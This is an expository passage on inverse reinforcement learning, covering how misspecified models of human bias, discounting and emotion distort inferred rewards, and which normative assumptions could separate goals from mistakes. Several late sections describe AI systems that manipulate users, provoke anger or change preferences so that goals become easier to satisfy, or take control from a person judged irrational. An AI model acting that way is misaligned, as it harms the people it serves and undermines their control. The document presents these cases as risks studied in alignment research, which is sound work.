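In one example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and so is the reward parameter $\theta$. Low values of $\theta$ favour low actions and high values favour high ones. The person's $\theta$ is close to 0, but she has an odd attraction to a tiny interval around the action 1. The observer sees her take that action once and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide and the attraction multiplies its probability by a billion, fewer than one in a thousand of her actions fall inside it, so her policy is almost the same as the one the observer's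 model gives for her true $\theta$.

The result is also less alarming than it sounds, because the observer would hardly ever see the misleading action. The construction starts with the recorded actions, and a bias is then invented at exactly those points.

The encouraging result concerns the average over the data a person would really produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*}\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

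Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\pi^{*}$ is the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the observer's model of it, both under the true reward $\theta^{*}$. States that the person visits more often get more weight. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues need two conditions for this. A single reward function must explain the data best, and both policies must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of an action's probability always curves downwards by at least $c$ as the parameters vary, so the probability can't fall and then rise again as a parameter increases. This second condition can fail even in simple problems, although it sounds natural because raising the reward for chocolate shouldn't make anyone switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid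 in which moving up is the best action if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

With unlimited data, the argument is short and needs log-concavity only for the observer's model. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ over the person's actions. The observer chooses the $\tilde\theta$ that makes it smallest, and the curvature means that $L$ rises by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2$ between there and the true reward. But no model can predict the person's actions better on average than her own policy does. If that policy scores $H$, then

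$$\frac{c}{2}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\;\le\;L(\theta^{*})-L(\tilde\theta)\;\le\;L(\theta^{*})-H$$

and the last difference is the average KL divergence.

The bound's usefulness depends on $c$. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, with the gap in reward as the unknown parameter, $c$ is the smallest value of $\beta^2p(1-p)$ over the possible gaps, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option. With $\beta = 1$ and an average KL divergence of 0.01, the bound puts the observer's estimate within about 0.44 of the truth if the gap is at most 2. If the gap can be as large as 7, the bound is 4.7, which is too loose to be of much use. Someone who almost never errs gives the observer almost no information about the size of the gap, so a slight error in the model can change the estimate a lot.

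Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from particular biases. If the observer assumes a discount factor of $\tilde\gamma$ and the person's is $\gamma^{*}$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^{*})}\,\lvert\tilde\gamma-\gamma^{*}\rvert$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this comes to 3.6. Mistaking a person who always picks the same option for one who tosses a coin gives a divergence of only 0.69. The formula guarantees that the divergence disappears as the observer's discount factor approaches the right one, but says nothing useful about an error of 0.01.

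Their experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In three grid worlds, an agent could reach a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, and the observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some agents underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from how an agent flew. These agents misjudged the strength of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the observer's model of the agent led to small errors in the inferred reward.

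Hong and colleagues also collected landings by 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A network trained to imitate all ten served as the "true" human policy. The observer's model was a mixture of this network and a near-perfect pilot. As the network's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, and no small modelling error produced a very inaccurate estimate.

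This is some evidence that real human mistakes don't behave like the adversarial ones. But the observer's model improved by moving directly towards the correct answer, whereas a researcher who adds a new bias to a model may fix one error and introduce another. The unknown reward was also a single number, and pooling ten people into one network hid the differences between them.

### Which differences are harmless

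Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask exactly how a person's behaviour can differ from an observer's model without misleading the observer. They assume unlimited data and let the reward function take any form. They use two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard also requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

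For an observer who assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β, their theorems have these consequences:

| How the person really chooses | What the observer is certain to get right |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with a different β | The ranking of all policies |
| β varies between states but stays above 0 | The best policies |
| An emotion makes a worse action the most likely one in some state | Neither |
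| Noise over whole paths, with soft values | Neither |
| A different discount factor | Neither |

The observer correctly infers which policies are best if the action the person takes most often in each state is also the best one, however her other choices are distributed. The theorem also requires that she sometimes takes every action, but Skalse and Abate expect that most methods could work without this requirement. The man who answered 100 messages meets the first condition when all his answers are pooled, so the observer who ignored the provocations was still right that he prefers to be polite.

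An observer who correctly infers the best policies may still misjudge how much each choice matters. Suppose a person makes two unrelated choices. In the first, the better option is worth 1 more and her β is 2. In the second, it is worth 2 more, but she is tired and her β is 0.5. An observer who assumes a β of 1 infers gaps of 2 and 1. The observer identifies the better option in both cases, but a robot that used these estimates and could help with only one choice would pick the first, even though the second matters more to her.

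The first row of the table is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β can do serious harm, because Skalse and Abate's observer can rescale the reward. If the true β is half what she assumes, she infers rewards half as large as they are, and the ranking stays the same. An observer who has to decide whether a pellet is worth 10 or 1 can't rescale the reward in this way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to agents that use soft values. A person with a different β acts exactly like one with the assumed β and a rescaled reward, provided the observer allows rewards that large. Measured by the observer's model, the value that such a person loses is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β. That square is 0.01 for an error of 10 per cent and 0.25 for an error of 50 per cent.

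Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes perfect choice has no protection against errors in that model, even by the weaker standard.

### When a nearly correct model isn't enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), on which nearly all pairs score about 0.5. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

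The reason is the potential-based bonus described earlier, which changes the reward but not the behaviour. Suppose the pellet is worth 1 and the crumb 2. A rat with a discount factor of 0.9 then values the right-hand branch at 0.9 and prefers to go left. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89. Under that assumption, one reward function that fits the rat's behaviour perfectly gives a penalty of 890 for entering the passage and a reward of about 1,001 for pressing the lever. To her, turning right is worth $-890+0.89\times1{,}001\approx0.9$. With the correct discount factor it is worth about 10.9, so a robot that pursued this reward on the rat's behalf would turn right.

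A wrong belief about what actions do causes the same problem. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might move the agent straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for every outcome, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so an observer can't tell them apart from behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

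Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality, is safe against small errors in the observed policy. An agent that slightly prefers right and one that slightly prefers left act almost alike. At β = 1, an agent turns right with probability 50.25 per cent if the reward for right is 0.01 higher, and 49.75 per cent if it is 0.01 lower. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because a reward function can combine large amounts that don't affect behaviour, such as the same constant for every outcome, with a tiny preference that does.

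### How both results can be true

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems make different assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best and that moving away from it always makes the fit worse. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, so the reward can always change in some directions without changing the behaviour. In those directions the curvature $c$ is 0, which makes Hong and colleagues' bound infinite.

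Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold. They also criticise the use of squared distance, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede part of this. They deliberately set aside the question of uniqueness, and warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

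The worst cases, however, require strange rewards. If the observer of the rat knows that no single reward or penalty exceeds 10, a bonus of this kind can shift the value of turning right by only about 0.1 when her discount factor is off by 0.01. She would then give bad advice only if the two branches were almost equally good. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. They also point out that their definition of safety is not met if there is even one bad pair of rewards, however unlikely.

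An observer choosing among a few plausible goals can therefore expect better models to help. Skalse and Abate themselves cite Chan and colleagues' simulations as evidence that reducing the error in the model reduces the error in the inferred reward, in a longer account of their work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). But the observer has to get the list of plausible goals from something other than the behaviour. An observer who has no such list and lets a flexible program search through all reward functions is much closer to the pessimistic case.

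### What simulated people leave out

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they saw no reliable way to check inferences about real ones. They could have asked people to report their own rewards, but biases may affect those reports too. If the researchers misunderstood the biases, they would misread both the behaviour and the reports and might never find out. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a goal, landing on a visible pad. However, their experiment can't show how people pursue goals of their own.

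The simulations therefore show what an observer could learn if people had these biases, but not which biases people have or how strong they are. Each of Chan and colleagues' simulated people also had only one kind of bias, always at the same strength, whereas real people have several at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier attempts to learn or model human suboptimality generally assume a policy that stays fixed over time.

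Moods and emotions can make a bias come and go, which can mislead an observer who assumes it is constant. Suppose the pellet is worth 10 and the rat is short-sighted only when agitated, which is half the time. It turns left when agitated and right when calm. An observer knows that the pellet is worth 10 or 30 and has correctly identified the rat's short-sightedness, but assumes that the rat is always short-sighted. She therefore takes the first right turn as proof that the pellet is worth 30.

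## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The observer of the agitated rat could avoid her mistake if she learned how the rat plans as well as what it wants, but she can't learn both from behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation can't work out its reward without assuming something about its planner.

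### Many explanations for every policy

Suppose the rat has a crumb worth 2 on its left and always turns left. At least four kinds of planner can explain this:

| Planner | Value of the pellet | Why the rat turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, $\gamma=0.9$ | 1 | Turning right is worth only 0.9 |
| Short-sighted, $\gamma=0.1$ | 10 | Turning right seems to be worth only 1 |
| Far-sighted, but picks the lowest value | 10 | Turning right is worth 9, so the rat avoids it |
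| Turns left whatever the reward | Anything | The reward has no effect |

The last row proves the general result. A planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is, so for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

The third row also generalises. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then

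$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

so someone who pursues her goals brilliantly acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever a helper does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could lose. Suppose it has to choose one of two options for a person, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. The worst possible mistake loses her 2. A helper that always picks the first option may be making that mistake. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. Watching the person first doesn't improve the guarantee, since every reward function fits what she does.

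### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data and prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any planner and reward that fit a policy. A program that contains both can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
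2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a "degenerate" pair, which fits the behaviour but explains nothing. One such pair has a planner that always returns the policy and a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both signs in the second.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
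4. A reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what a person wants and where she errs, is probably longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They prove the third step for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary across cultures and individuals, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for separating goals from errors.

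The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If a person's brain contains something like a goal and a planner, a reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce her behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because any program for the policy would have to include the reasonable pair or something equally long. The long history of failure doesn't show much either. Physicists don't have a complete theory of the universe, but that doesn't give us a reason to think the simplest theory that fits everything would be false.

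The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong. Changing two signs hardly affects the length of a program, and it isn't clear which version would be shorter, since a planner that minimises costs is as easy to write as one that maximises rewards. Someone using Occam's razor could therefore divide the person's behaviour correctly into a goal and a planner and still get the goal backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann say that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. For example, a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself.

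### Ambiguity that more environments can reduce

Even an observer who knows the planner cannot tell from behaviour whether the reward includes a potential-based bonus. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only ambiguity left if the agent chooses by the Boltzmann formula with soft values and the observer also knows the discount factor and how the environment works.

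New environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity. Suppose the observer knows that the rat is a perfect planner with $\gamma=0.9$. The lever might be worth 10 and entering the passage nothing, or the lever might be worth 5 and entering the passage 4.5. Turning right is worth 9 in both cases. The observer can tell which is true by ending the trial as soon as the rat enters the passage. In the first case, turning right is then worth 0, so the rat takes the crumb. In the second case, it is worth 4.5, so the rat still turns right.

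Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that a wide enough range of environments removes the ambiguity for agents that choose perfectly, apart from the reward's zero point and unit, which don't affect which outcomes the agent prefers. But if the planner is unknown, new environments don't always help. A rat with both its planner and its reward reversed would behave like the original rat in every maze.

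An observer who only wants to predict what the rat will do can use any of these pairs, because they all make the same predictions. But it matters which pair is correct if she wants to help the rat get something it fails to get for itself.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

She could assume that people are at least fairly good at getting what they want. This excludes the reversed planner, but it encourages her to explain every mistake as a preference. Under the degenerate reward of 1 for whatever a person does, that person is perfectly rational. The reward built from the logarithms of choice probabilities likewise explains noisy choices as preferences. Under that reward, someone who puts off the dentist for years counts as preferring the delay. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that such a reward need not be the agent's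 own.

The observer therefore has to restrict the reward as well, for example by requiring one simple reward to explain behaviour in many situations. She could also restrict the errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest favouring planners that make good use of limited thinking time, as in Lieder and Griffiths' resource-rational analysis. Armstrong and Mindermann think this might work in theory but would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The observer could avoid that objection by using the person's own goals, but those are what she is trying to find out.

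### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from examples. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes steep discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. A computer trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

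The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function, approximates the Bellman update, and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network to reproduce a person's biases. The observer can also keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour.

The impossibility result means that an observer needs further assumptions to infer a person's rewards from behaviour. In two algorithms, she assumes that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. In the first, she trains a network to model the person's planning on tasks where she knows the rewards, then freezes it and uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second, she knows none of the rewards, so she also assumes that the person is close to rational. She first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards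 together to fit the person's behaviour.

Economists also use known rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known, as in a game where the server gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

Shah and colleagues used random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated five biases: a short planning horizon, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, and overconfidence and underconfidence about the most likely result of a move. Adding a perfect planner and a noisy version of each agent made 12 demonstrators. Both algorithms received 8,000 of a demonstrator's policies, and the first also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum. These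 are the averages for each half of the demonstrators:

| The observer's model of the planner | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network learned by assuming near-rationality | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner designed for an optimal agent | 96% | 48% |

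The learned networks never did as badly as inference based on a wrong assumption sometimes did. But when the demonstrations had no noise, the exact planner inferred better rewards than any of the networks, although it had the wrong model for five of the six demonstrators. For the sixth, a perfect planner, the exact planner scored 98 per cent and the learned networks less than 90. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks lose more by planning approximately than they gain by learning the demonstrators' biases.

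That conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy demonstrators, where the learned networks did much better than the exact planner. A fairer test would have included an exact planner designed for noisy choices. The task was also easy, because a biased demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals most of what a helper needs to know.

Knowing some of the rewards improved the results for only six of the 12 demonstrators. The score rose from 76 to 99 per cent for the noisy, naive hyperbolic discounter, but fell from 87 to 82 per cent for the overconfident agent without noise. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because the second algorithm starts from a network that already plans well, which is a nearly correct model of most of these demonstrators, while the first has to learn planning from the biased examples alone.

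Removing this head start from the second algorithm reduced its average score to 2.6 per cent but made the network better at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls but kept the rewards, the network predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves without the head start, against 64 per cent with it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, because the rewards were almost useless on their own even though they fitted the behaviour well when combined with the network.

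All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks. Using known rewards also requires someone to decide what the person wanted. Researchers can assign a goal in a game, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad, but not when someone is angry with his brother.

### Reports, regret and self-control

People also give evidence about their mistakes when they say what they want, apologise for what they did, or give their car keys to a friend before they start drinking. But these are also actions, and an observer has to interpret them. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) points out that one of the simplest readings of everything people have written about their preferences is that people are always rational and their statements are "speech acts", which they make because doing so serves some purpose, whether or not the statements are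 true.

*normative assumptions regret*, a post on an AI research forum, describes a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. She might prefer the sword, or she might prefer the iPhone but like complaining about it. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret are honest can conclude that the person prefers the sword.

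Even then, the person could be completely irrational. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail at lying. The observer can test this by letting her do something that raises her chance of getting the sword. If she does it, and her actions repeatedly match her words in other situations, the simplest explanation is that she is rational. So Occam's razor is useful once the observer has made an assumption about regret, but that assumption isn't always true. Someone who thanks an elderly relative for an iPhone may just be polite, and a rule that lists all such exceptions would be complicated again.

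Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on Armstrong's post that an observer could compare what people do with what they approve of. Both depend on the same preferences but often different biases. For example, people discount the future less when they say what they want than when they choose, so the difference might reveal the bias. This would work less well for emotions, because an angry man may approve of the harsh message he sends.

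Attempts at self-control seem more convincing than words, since they take effort. Beth walks further to avoid the doughnut shop. If the observer assumes that she doesn't simply enjoy walking, the detour shows that she prefers the café when she sets out, but not that this preference should outweigh the one she would have at the shop door. People can also commit themselves to things they would reject when calmer, as when someone sends an angry letter tonight so that they can't reconsider it tomorrow.

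### Stating the assumptions openly

Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs about rewards and rationality that an observer has to add to her observations "normative assumptions". Such an assumption favours one pair of planner and reward over another that predicts the same behaviour. Since no observation can show that the assumption is correct, *normative assumptions regret* treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and they often agree. For example, almost everyone thinks that being swayed by an irrelevant number is an error and not something a person values.

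It is unclear how many assumptions a computer would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for it to understand what psychologists and novelists have written about them, and it learns the rest from those writings. In his pessimistic scenario, the two categories are too entangled for this to work. He argues that the bias of being swayed by an irrelevant number has almost the same form as a taste and is less similar to other biases. A computer could then learn every example correctly and still misclassify new cases, however intelligent it was.

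A normative assumption can also concern what happens inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who decides to stay in a hand. She may want to win money and calculate from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same decision. If the player were a program, we could see whether it based its estimate on the cards or on the opponent's behaviour.

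*normative assumptions need not be complex* proposes a general rule of this kind. The rule searches an agent's code for one part that assigns numbers to sequences of events and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, then treats the numbers as the reward. Such a rule can be much shorter than the reward function it finds. But it would find nothing in a human brain, which isn't written as code with separate parts for goals and planning. In both examples, the observer also has to assume that the parts of the program do what they appear to do.

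### Two readings of an outburst

The same problem arises with the man who answered 100 messages. A temporary change in his reward explained his outbursts. A harsh answer was normally worth 2 less to him than a polite one, but a provocation made it worth 0.76 more.

Changing the stakes could distinguish this explanation from a lower or negative β. But it can't distinguish a real change of goal from a planner that makes the corresponding mistake. Let $p$ be the man's ordinary planner, $R$ his calm reward and $m\,r_e$ the amount that anger adds. Now define another planner by

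$$p'(R)=p(R+m\,r_e)$$

This planner always pursues the calm reward, but after a provocation it overestimates the value of a harsh answer by 2.76. It predicts the same behaviour as the temporary reward change whatever the stakes, including when his boss provokes him. The tests described earlier can therefore tell particular models apart, but they can't show whether anger changed what he wanted or made him misjudge the value of a harsh answer.

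A program that helps him with his messages has to choose between these readings. If the outburst is a mistake, the program should hold back the harsh answer, because sending it would lower his reward by 2. If it is a real preference, the program should send the answer, because holding it back would lower his reward by 0.76. To maximise his expected reward, the program should hold the answer back if the probability that the outburst is a mistake is more than about 28 per cent. But it can't work out that probability from his behaviour, because both readings predict the same actions.

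*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* discusses a similar case, in which a robot manipulates a person into pursuing a different goal. The robot can interpret the new behaviour as irrational, or as rational under a compound reward that includes being manipulated. The second interpretation gives the robot a reason to manipulate the person whenever the new goal is easier to satisfy. A program that treated every angry wish as a real preference could likewise gain by making its user angry.

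### Which reward should count

Suppose the man's goals really do change when he is angry. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies people whose reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes their beliefs and emotions. It calls a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. Including the emotion in the state, as Keramati and Gutkin do with hunger, produces a single formula but doesn't remove this ambiguity, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give the man's goals when he is angry.

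The program could count only the calm reward. This fits the common practice of waiting before making an important decision, and it gives the program no reason to provoke anyone. The main objection is that calm people are sometimes wrong. Anger often involves judging that another person is responsible for a harm, and that judgement may be correct. Someone who has put up with mistreatment for years may recognise it only when she is angry.

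Carroll and colleagues raise a similar problem for a program that always uses the reward function a person had at the start. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if a helper is sure of a person's real reward and models her as irrational, it has a reason to take control away from her.

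A program could instead use the reward the person would endorse after careful reflection. She could then decide that some of her anger was justified and some wasn't. But the result can depend on how she reflects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and that some people change their minds about what is rational when an experimenter argues for one side. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), preferences also form partly through interaction, so a program that guides her reflection may help create the preferences she then endorses.

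Specifying the right kind of reflection in advance leads to a regress. The AI safety researcher Joel Saarinen observes that rules for weighing past and future selves need a justification, which may itself need another. He would stop when further justification makes no meaningful difference, but two people who start from different rules might stop at different points.

A third approach is to judge each moment by the reward the person has at that moment, and add up the results:

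$$U=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at time $t$. An hour of anger counts as much as an hour of calm, which seems fair to the person at every stage of life. But the sum rewards a program for changing people. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one is worth −100 to him. It turns him into someone who likes them, and each later one is worth 100. After ten conspiracy theories the total is 800, so by this measure the program should show them to him. The sum also requires a common unit for calm and angry rewards, which choices don't provide because β and the size of the reward are confounded.

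A program could avoid these problems by influencing people only when all their possible selves would approve, but it would often do nothing, because there is often nothing they would all approve of. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still fairly optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

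### Whether a person has a single reward function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the search for the right reward function starts from a poor description of people. A reward function always ranks one of two outcomes higher or treats them as equally good, but people may have no settled answer when they compare loyalty to a friend with honesty, for example. A reward that depends only on the present state and action also can't express some preferences about a whole course of events, such as wanting to keep a promise made years ago.

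Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to make a choice. A man who sends a harsh message may care about both fairness and kindness without a fixed rate for trading one against the other. Anger may then make him think about fairness without replacing one complete reward function with another. They suggest alternatives such as giving each outcome several values, or a range of values, so that some outcomes remain incomparable.

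This is a more believable account of mixed feelings, but it doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result. A model with several values and a way of weighing them has more parts than one with a single reward, so more combinations can explain the same behaviour. The observer still has to decide whether the angry man gave his values different weights or made a mistake in weighing them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI assistant should follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, instead of trying to maximise one person's reward. For the man's messages, such a standard might be to hold a harsh answer for ten minutes and then send it if he still wants to. The program could follow this rule without knowing which reward is really his. But the people who agree on the rule would still have to choose between ten minutes and a week,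 and a longer delay gives more weight to what he wants when he is calm.
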